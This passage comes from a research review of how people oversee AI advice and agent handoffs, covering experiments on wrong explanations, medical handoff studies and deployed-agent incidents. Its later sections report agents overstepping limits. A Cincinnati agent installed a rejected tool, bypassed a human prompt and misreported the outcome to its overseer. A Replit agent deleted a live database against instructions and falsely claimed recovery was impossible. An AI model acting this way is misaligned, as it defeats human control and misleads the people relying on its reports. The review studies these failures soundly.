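Such an experiment would provide the three detection rates for the break-even calculation, but it would have to be much larger than the building study. If results varied as much between people as they did in the final building test, detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 300 people in each group. A bank is unlikely to have that many reviewers available, but it could reduce the number required by asking each reviewer to judge many cases instead of six.

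## Experiments on people: wrong advice, trust, and what makes them check

An agent that escalates a case may also recommend the wrong decision. Suppose the bank's agent holds the £4,800 transfer but suggests releasing it because the customer has paid this payee before. The reason is true and sounds sensible, but the transfer is fraudulent, and the reviewer can stop it only by rejecting the advice. Experiments with wrong advice test whether people reject it, and some also show what makes people check.

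### Explanations that argue for the wrong answer

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each judged 16 listings using photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had already decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

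Half of the participants saw a short explanation with the advice. Half of each group also saw the model's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the technical details alone. When the AI was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer, as an agent's usually would.

Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515). The published confidence interval implies an effect between about 8 points fewer overrides and about 4 points more, so the result doesn't show that explanations of wrong advice are harmless. The interval is wide partly because each participant saw only about four pieces of wrong advice.

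Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points with explanations, but Mishra and colleagues conclude that people became more willing to agree with the AI, not better at telling right advice from wrong. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored about 75%, while the best of the four groups scored 66.9%.

Splitting the advice into parts had a clearer downside. It lowered overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040), though it also raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%. The change came from listings where the two partial verdicts agreed. On those, overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, and acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%. Where the verdicts disagreed, people behaved almost exactly as they did without seeing them.

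Participants seem to have taken agreement between the AI's two partial verdicts as confirmation, although the AI was right equally often whether they agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. The figures for wrong advice with agreeing verdicts come from only eight listings, so their exact size is uncertain. A handoff record could easily create the same impression of confirmation. If an agent reports that the payment history, the customer's messages and the account notes all point to a safe transfer, the reviewer may treat them as three separate confirmations, although one model interpreted all three.

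Splitting advice raised accuracy by 4.9 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.1 points when the advice was wrong, so it helps overall only if the advice is right more than about 55% of the time. If the advice is right 75% of the time, the gain is about 2 points. But agents tend to escalate hard cases, and the AI in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife study was right on only 57.7% of the images it deferred. If the effects on car buyers stayed the same size at that level of accuracy, the gain would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

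### How far a false explanation moves belief

In the used-car study, people could only accept or reject the advice. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, measured smaller shifts in belief by having 1,192 people in the United States rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system declared the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model.

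A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. One point on this scale separates "probably true" from the midpoint, so the explanation moved belief in true headlines by almost three quarters of that distance. But the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift for both kinds of headline. If a bank's reviewers reacted the same way, removing the explanation but keeping the wrong recommendation would remove less than half of the influence.

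The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But a larger change doesn't necessarily mean the deceptive explanation was more persuasive, because someone who already believes a true headline has little room to move when an honest explanation confirms it. The researchers also didn't include this comparison in their original analysis plan.

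Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning the facts they gave would not establish the verdict even if true. This made them 0.35 points less persuasive for false headlines (p = .02) but had no clear effect for true ones (p = .13). A reviewer may be able to spot this kind of flaw without opening the case file. The bank agent's claim about the daily limit has no such flaw, because a transfer over the limit would justify a hold.

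One of the paper's trivia examples is also wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, though flight recorders are bright orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, but the error casts some doubt on the researchers' fact-checking.

### Does expertise protect?

Most reviewers know more about their work than these participants knew about cars or the news. Before their experiment on deferral, Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. For some cases they also saw an AI system's predictions, and half of the clinicians were shown heatmaps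 marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

The researchers deliberately biased the models used in three of the six cases with AI predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. A heatmap could expose such a bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had intended these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was going wrong.

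Heatmaps mostly did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were right. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 points. Each patient required three judgements, so this was about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. With heatmaps, the loss was 9.1 points. The published estimate of the improvement is 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

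The loss came mainly from lower specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. The bank reviewer who needlessly investigated the rent payment made the same kind of error.

A heatmap may be a particularly poor way to reveal a mistake. A doctor who sees shading over a bone has to work out that the model is ignoring the lungs, then decide what that means for the diagnosis. Radiologists might do this more easily than the clinicians in the study. A sentence such as "I predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would be much easier to judge, but the experiment didn't test one. The experiment shows that clinical training doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, but it doesn't show that clinicians would overlook every bad reason.

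Other studies of clinicians find that simple explanations add little to AI advice in general. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's advice strongly influenced them, but explanations did not increase its influence. More experienced doctors responded much as others did. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more or less likely to change their prescriptions because of them. A bank therefore can't find out how its agent's reasons affect reviewers by asking reviewers whether they find the reasons useful.

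The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

Outside medicine, results are mixed on whether knowledge protects people from wrong advice. In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often (p = .025). In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation (p = .02). Self-ratings partly measure confidence, so the second result may reflect overconfidence more than expertise. A bank would learn more about its reviewers by testing them on closed cases than by counting their years of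 service.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting the AI's answer, and an explanation changes their behaviour only if it reduces that effort enough.

Suppose the reviewer can accept the agent's advice, check it in k minutes, or work out the answer unaided in t minutes. Let e be the reviewer's estimate of the chance the advice is wrong, and let L be the harm an error would do the reviewer, expressed in minutes. If checking finds every error, then checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both t and eL.

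For example, if the reviewer thinks 10% of the advice is wrong and an error would lose them 30 minutes, accepting the advice loses them 3 minutes on average. It is then worth spending two minutes on a check, but not five, even if doing the whole task would take an hour. L is the reviewer's own loss, which may be no more than an awkward conversation with a manager. The bank loses £4,800, so it would want the reviewer to check much more often than the reviewer's own interests require.

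According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people judged the nutritional content of a photographed meal. Checking the AI's list of ingredients and their calories was hardly easier than estimating from scratch.

To vary the effort required, the researchers ran five experiments with 731 people in total, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

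| Change to the task | Estimated reduction in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| Highlight the path in an easy maze (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlight the path in a medium maze (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlight the path in a hard maze (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlight the path instead of listing directions, medium maze | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlight the path instead of listing directions, hard maze | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
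| Pay $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each right answer, hard maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates come from statistical models and are not percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, the data don't establish whether overreliance fell.

Highlighting the path gave a clear benefit only in the hard mazes, where finding the exit unaided took the most effort. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information but helped no more than giving no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Participants were also willing to give up more pay for highlighted paths than for written directions, which suggests that they valued the saving in effort.

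Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They collected results for 29 tasks from published experiments. People with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people with AI also outperformed both when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation.

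The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and one of the five successes is the maze study itself. They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a person making a single decision, though it may help someone debugging the AI, as it would have in the example of the bank's broken screening tool.

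Verification is harder to apply to escalations than to mazes. A valid path proves that an exit is right, but, as Fok and Weld point out, an invalid path doesn't rule out a valid one. Similarly, the bank's reviewer disproved the claim about the limit but had not shown that the transfer was safe. The handoff has to make the transfer itself easy to check, for example by showing the payee's old and new account numbers side by side, along with the date of the change.

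Reviewers also have to know which check to make. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it. If someone chose the wrong test, a correct reason could have helped by naming the part of the program to test, but faster testing tools would not have helped.

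*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* goes further than the maze results and claims that checking must be less of a burden than accepting without checking. If accepting takes one click, this is impossible unless the burden of accepting includes the expected harm from mistakes. The book acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks. A reviewer of such an agent may have to examine hundreds of actions, and no one has shown that a single highlighted path could summarise them.

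### Trust after errors, and warnings that people ignore

Overriding the AI more often does not always improve decisions. People in the used-car study rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of their judgements, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes because the advice was right. If they had rejected advice at random, about three quarters of the rejections would have been mistakes, so they were only slightly better than chance at finding the AI's errors.

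In an escalation, the corresponding mistake is to dismiss a justified hold. A reviewer who has disproved several of an agent's reasons might start doing this routinely. The experiments with cars, headlines and mazes can't show how quickly that would happen. Mishra and colleagues never told participants which answers were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training, because earlier research had found that people react strongly when they see an algorithm make mistakes.

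Danry and colleagues asked about trust only once, after all 20 statements. People who reported more trust in the AI had been more influenced by wrong verdicts without explanations. When the verdict came with an explanation, trust made no further detectable difference. Perhaps a plausible explanation can influence even distrustful people. But participants who found the AI convincing may have reported more trust as a result, so the experiment doesn't show that lower trust would have protected them.

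There is better evidence that doubt can make people rely less on correct advice. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's advice, whether or not it was right, when a second opinion disagreed with it. In the bird study by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, non-experts more often passed up right answers when the example photographs were wrong. Neither result comes from months of work with one agent, but both suggest that reviewers who lose trust in an agent may also distrust it when it is right.

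The rule for when to check suggests another way wrong reasons could cause this problem. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 holds contain a real fault, and the agent gives a correct reason for ten of them and a wrong reason for the other ten. At the detection rates from the earlier illustration, 0.95 and 0.20, the reviewer finds on average 9.5 faults in the first ten and 2 in the second, or about 12 in total. The reviewer therefore believes that about 12% of holds are justified, when the true figure is 20%.

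If a check takes three minutes and missing a fault would lose the reviewer 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when more than 15% of holds are justified. The true rate is above that threshold, but the rate the reviewer has observed is below it, so it seems sensible to stop checking. The observed rate is too low because the reviewer followed the agent's wrong reason on some justified holds, never found the fault, and counted them as false alarms. These figures are invented. A bank could reduce this effect by tracing later losses back to the original holds and telling reviewers about them.

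### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers tested the remedies below on finished answers or work, not on cases an agent had escalated. The closest tests are the deferral experiments by Bondi and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues, which varied what people saw when an AI declined to answer.

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this and other "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before relying on an AI, such as a delay before its explanation appears. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these features reduced acceptance of wrong predictions but also of right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that let its reviewers choose their own interface might end up with a worse one.

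Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict also gives only limited protection. Danry and colleagues had all participants rate each statement first, and false explanations still changed their beliefs. No group saw the verdict before rating, so the experiment can't show how much rating first reduced the effect.

To have the reviewer decide first, the bank would hide the agent's reason until the reviewer has read the file and noted any concerns. The reviewer would then lose most of the time that a correct reason saves, but the bank could limit this loss by using the procedure only for large or irreversible payments.

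Showing evidence in parts has had disappointing results so far. Mishra and colleagues found that agreeing verdicts made people miss more errors. They suggested showing the parts only when they disagree and explaining what the disagreement implies about the AI's reliability, but they have not yet tested this. They also cite an earlier study in which the person and the AI each gave an opinion on separate aspects of a decision and then discussed their differences. People relied on the AI more appropriately than they did with conventional explanations, but discussion would take a reviewer longer than reading a reason.

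*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had important effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence could be harmful because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

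Telling reviewers how uncertain the advice is takes almost none of their time. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which estimates of correctness or uncertainty helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. This works only if the estimates are accurate, unlike the made-up figures that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's trained model produced. A company could instead calculate the estimate from the agent's record on similar cases.

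Uncertainty is also less informative after an escalation than before it. If an agent escalates whenever its confidence is below 80%, the reviewer already knows that it was unsure about every case sent for this reason. A score of 60% might still help the reviewer decide which case to open first.

Higher rewards reduced overreliance in the mazes, where the researchers knew the right exit and could pay for each right answer immediately. A bank may not learn for weeks whether a released transfer was fraudulent. If it paid reviewers for each fraud they stopped, they would have a reason to hold legitimate payments too. Telling reviewers to be more careful costs nothing, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* objects that this "treats attention as a personality trait".

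## Observation of real handoffs: hospitals and deployed agents

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse usually notes the reason for the visit. This note is much like an agent's stated reason. It is only a few words long, the doctor can read it before examining the patient, and it may leave out the most dangerous part of the problem.

### A few words on a triage form

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments from 2011 to 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. In 4.1% of the visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure).

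All the patients had heart failure, so the notes that mentioned it were true, but they were incomplete if the patient also had a clot. The laboratory experiments on wrong explanations did not isolate the effect of a true but incomplete reason, and this study provides some evidence of that effect from real work.

The table gives the results after Ly and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

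| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to clot test, if tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
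| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including at the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors who received a note about heart failure tested more often for heart failure, and about a third less often for a clot, than doctors who did not. But almost the same share of patients in both groups were found to have a clot within 30 days. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note was associated with delayed diagnosis, not with a lower risk of having a clot.

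Mention of heart failure was associated with 46 fewer clot tests and 1.5 fewer immediate diagnoses per 1,000 patients, or about 31 tests avoided for each diagnosis delayed. The researchers could not determine how the delays affected patients, so it is unclear whether this was a bad exchange. The difference in diagnoses is also much less certain than the difference in testing, because it rests on very few people. Only about 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure, and doctors found a clot during the visit in about two of those patients. The unadjusted rate in the other group would have predicted about eleven.

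### Did the note cause the difference?

The nurses did not mention heart failure at random. JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup*, a commentary for emergency doctors, points out that 43.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it had previously been hospitalized for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others. The patients with these notes also had fewer risk factors for clots. Given these differences, a doctor could reasonably have tested them less often without having read the note.

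Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor. They also repeated the analysis on a smaller set of matched patients and got similar but less precise results. But their records did not include everything the doctors saw, such as swollen legs or a patient coughing up blood. A patient might also have said "it's my heart failure again" to both the nurse and the doctor. In that case, the patient's own words, rather than the note, would have influenced the doctor. JournalFeed adds that some of the tests the study counted also have other uses.

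The 30-day figures are the best answer to these doubts. If doctors had tested less because the patients were at lower risk, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have clots. The confidence interval includes a rate up to 0.23 points lower, about a fifth of the usual 1.1%, which is a smaller drop than the one-third fall in testing. But this reasoning holds only if the clots found within 30 days were already there at the visit. Some may have formed afterwards, and if more of these were in patients with worse heart failure, they could hide a lower risk on the day those patients came in.

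Ly and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first information they receive. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* uses the term more narrowly. It says that even a random number can act as an anchor, and that an anchor changes how people weigh what they learn without fundamentally changing what they look for. In the study by Ly and colleagues, however, the initial mention of heart failure was relevant to breathlessness, and the tests doctors ordered reflect what they looked for. The data therefore don't identify the mental process, but they do suggest that, in ordinary work with real consequences, a few true words can move a trained person's investigation towards one explanation and away from another.

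Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. JournalFeed disagrees, attributing the problem to how doctors respond to the information rather than to the nurse giving it. Ly and colleagues' suggestion is easier to carry out, because a company can redesign a form more reliably than it can change its reviewers' habits. An agent could write "the payee's account number changed at 9.12 this morning" and leave out its theory of the case. But it would still have to choose which observation to report, and "the amount is £4,800" would have sent the bank's reviewer to the daily limit just as surely.

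### Structured handoffs between doctors

Hospital doctors also hand cases to one another at the end of each shift. I-PASS is a widely used format for these handoffs, and its name lists five elements:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
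- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the receiving doctor repeats the case back, so that the first doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

The main study is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). Nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the I-PASS handoff format, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Besides the format, the doctors received a two-hour workshop, practice sessions and feedback from senior colleagues. Research nurses looked for errors in patient records, incident reports and staff surveys. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

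Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harms fell from 4.7 to 3.3, or about one fewer harm for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group, so other safety work in the same hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. The nurses also knew which period they were recording, so they may simply have become less thorough. Harms that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, at 3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions, which counts against that explanation. But it is difficult to judge whether a harm was preventable, and the two doctors agreed only 72% of the time before they discussed their differences. The fall in errors in taking histories and examining patients, from 43 to none, is so complete that a difference in recording may explain some of it.

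Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six, so better handoffs did not reliably reduce errors by enough for the study to detect at a single hospital. Because the hospitals introduced all the elements together, the results can't show how much the repeat-back or any other element contributed.

### Later studies of I-PASS

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. Doctors in training reported 47% fewer harms from bad handoffs afterwards. Minor harms fell from 17.5 to 9.3 a year for each doctor and major ones from 1.7 to 0.9. The share of spoken handoffs with a good repeat-back rose from 31% to 83%.

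This outcome is weaker than the one in 2014, because the doctors who reported the harms had themselves taken the training. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), a magazine report on the study, notes that the people measuring handoffs and harms could not be blinded to whether the programme had begun. The hospitals had also applied to take part, and the organisers chose them partly for the strength of their teams. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no connection to the company.

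A randomised trial in Argentina found no such benefit. Six children's intensive care units switched to I-PASS in random order during 2018 and 2019, so that units already using it could be compared with units still waiting. Staff followed the format much more closely after the switch, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without it. The result is consistent with anything from a 26% reduction, close to the 30% found in 2014, to a 34% increase. Intensive care staff already watch their patients closely, so better handoffs may prevent less harm there.

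*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* also reports better handoffs but no notable change in clinical outcomes, and says the study may have been too small to detect one. On this evidence, I-PASS reliably improves what doctors tell each other, and it probably reduces harm in some hospitals.

The repeat-back also seems hard to keep up. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, studied a children's department that had adopted I-PASS but no longer followed it as well. With a new handoff tool, doctors repeated the case back in 25% of handoffs. After further training, they did so in 37%, although they included the action list in 91%. Software could enforce the step by keeping a case locked until the reviewer types a summary, but hurried reviewers might paste in the agent's own words.

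### What repeating the case back can catch

A repeat-back can show whether the receiver understood the message, but not whether the message was true. If the bank's reviewer had written "you held this because it exceeds the daily limit", the agent could have confirmed that false reason, and the reviewer would have accepted it.

A restatement that includes the next step might work better. If the reviewer says "If the limit turns out to be fine, I will release the payment", anyone who knows about the new account details can object. This could work well between two doctors, because the first has usually met the patient and knows more than the summary contains. An agent could compare the plan with the rule that triggered the hold, if the harness supplied that rule. Without the rule, the agent might only produce another plausible account of its first reason. None of the I-PASS studies tested a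 handoff from software to a person.

The hospital studies also did not test whether what the doctors said was true. The observers in 2014 checked whether each handoff contained the required elements, and those in 2023 also rated how good some of them were. A clear, complete summary of the wrong diagnosis could have scored well, just as a clear description of the wrong blocker could have in ImpasseBench. The hospital evidence supports giving an agent's handoff a fixed structure with contingency plans, but it provides little information about how much harm a false entry does once that structure is in place.

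### Errors that turn into stories

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a deployed agent that reported events that never happened. The agent is Wu's personal assistant, built from language models, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. Between April and June 2026, Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated check showed the system was healthy.

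| Type of failure | Incidents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A monitor's own alarm did not work on the older command shell of the live computer |
| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert gave only a general error code when a supplier's free quota had run out |
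| The system turned bad input into false content | 4 | Error messages became a report on an industry crisis |
| Someone left out a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The industry crisis began with one malformed character in text that the assistant had collected. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the request failed. A logging function wrote the error message into the same stream as the job's results, so the next program stored it as news. A second language model, assigned to find themes in the stored material, found a series of error messages from a technical platform. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the assistant sent to Wu in a routine digest.

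Wu calls this failing plausibly. In his view, the model did what its developers had trained it to do, which was to write fluently about the material it was given, and the fault lay in the system that supplied the material. The most important fix changed a few characters to send error messages to a separate stream. Wu also added instructions against inventing facts, but treats them as the last line of defence.

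Another incident was closer to a handoff. The system saved an automated alert in the assistant's chat history as though it were part of the conversation. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant said it was following up on the alert and told him to give one of the computer's background programs access to the whole disk. A user who trusted that explanation would have weakened the computer's security to fix a problem the assistant had made up.

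Some false reports did not come from a language model. For weeks, the model failed during a weekly review, a simple backup program filled the message with leftover headings, and the status file still recorded that the model had done the work.

### An alert without its cause

In the case of the free quota alert, the reason for the failure was lost before it reached anyone. Wu's evening digest failed on two consecutive days because daytime jobs had used up the free allowance. The model supplier's response included this cause, but one program wrapped the response in a general server error, the next did not read the details, and the last reduced what was left to a code and a short phrase. The alert that arrived, "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", was true but gave almost no indication of the cause.

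An agent that receives only that phrase can escalate for a good reason and still be unable to state the cause correctly. Attaching the supplier's original response to the ticket would let the reviewer see the cause even if the agent misunderstood it.

The longest failure in Wu's study lasted 60 days. Backups to an external drive were failing because the operating system blocked the backup program. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. The same confusion could arise at the bank if an agent reports "no recent changes to the payee" when it lacks permission to see the change history. Wu's tools now mark a blocked search separately from one that found nothing, and an agent's ticket could do the same.

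Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, and nearly all of them passed throughout. This contrast is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have been silent. He also concedes that he may be an unusually attentive user. A reviewer with a long queue might not pause over a digest that only looked shallow.

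The study covers one system with one human operator. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without independent checking, and Claude also drafted the paper. The incident counts therefore can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. The chains of events are more useful, because Wu has published the full investigations and anyone running a similar system can check for the same weak points.

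### A request for permission that did not wait

The false content in Wu's incidents usually came from faulty input, but in a case at the University of Cincinnati the problem was the agent's own conduct. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a research group that used one agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for daily work and a second, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for oversight.

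The first agent had recommended installing a software tool. The second objected, and the head of the group decided against it. The first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down. Six hours later, the head of the group forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the agent for its insights from the day. It replied that the group's systems were fragile and that the tool was the solution. He answered "continué", by which he meant "go on".

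The agent wrote, in Spanish, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and ran the first command in the same turn. When that command stopped at a prompt that needed a human answer, the agent reran it with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the register of the group's 17 existing ones. The agent then installed another program for the whole computer and tried to use administrator rights, which the system refused. The head of the group noticed twelve minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop.

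The agent's sentence reads like an escalation, but the agent did not stop. A company that counted requests for approval by searching its messages would count this one, and a manager reading the chat later might assume that someone had agreed. A harness can remove the ambiguity by blocking the command until a person approves it through a separate control. The Cincinnati group had no such barrier. Its instructions told the agent to ask when uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking.

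Eighteen hours later, the agent sent the oversight agent an even more misleading report. The agent wrote that the installation had failed because a necessary program was missing, and that the group needed a secure way to manage such programs. The program was missing, but the 107 components had installed successfully, and the agent did not mention that the head of the group had decided against the tool. A reader who acted on the report would have looked for a way to give the agent the access that the system had rightly denied.

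The oversight agent found and removed the program installed for the whole computer. It missed the 107 components and the damaged register, which no one found until a detailed inspection three days after the incident. The misleading report may not be why the agent missed them, because its routine check did not cover those files. Still, anyone who believed the installation had failed would have had little reason to search for what it had left behind.

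When the head of the group later questioned the agent in detail, it gave a very different account and described its conduct as a serious breach of instructions. Cuadros and Maiga treat neither account as evidence of what caused the behaviour, because the second may have been a response to the questions, just as the first was a response to the unfinished task. They base the sequence of events on logs and files, which is also how they could tell that the first account was wrong.

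Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. A single case also can't separate the effect of the forwarded thread from the effects of the agent's wide access, its conflicting instructions or its earlier enthusiasm for the tool.

### A recovery that the agent called impossible

The Cincinnati agent described a partly successful installation as a failure. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from written instructions, reportedly described a recoverable loss as permanent.

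The user was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the live database of the app he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. By his account, when he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent answered that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. Lemkin later wrote that this was wrong and the rollback had worked.

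Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on X that the agent had deleted live data and said this should never have been possible. He said users could restore the company's backups with one click, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Masad and Lemkin agree about the deletion, and Masad's statement about backups is consistent with Lemkin's report that recovery was possible.

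The cause of the false answer is less certain. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated this, but it was a model's explanation of its own behaviour and nobody has tested it. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. That could explain why it was wrong about the rollback feature, but his company has an interest in the fault being easy to fix. Lemkin's account of the conversation may also be biased, because he was an angry customer, though the screenshots he posted support parts of it.

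The agent's statement was about what the user could still do, and a reader may not think to check that part of the handoff record. Someone who believes recovery is impossible stops trying, and may start to rebuild the data by hand or write new data over the old. The bank faces the same risk if its agent reports that a payment has gone through and can't be recalled. The platform could prevent this kind of error by checking for a backup itself and showing the result beside the agent's message.

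### The missing figures

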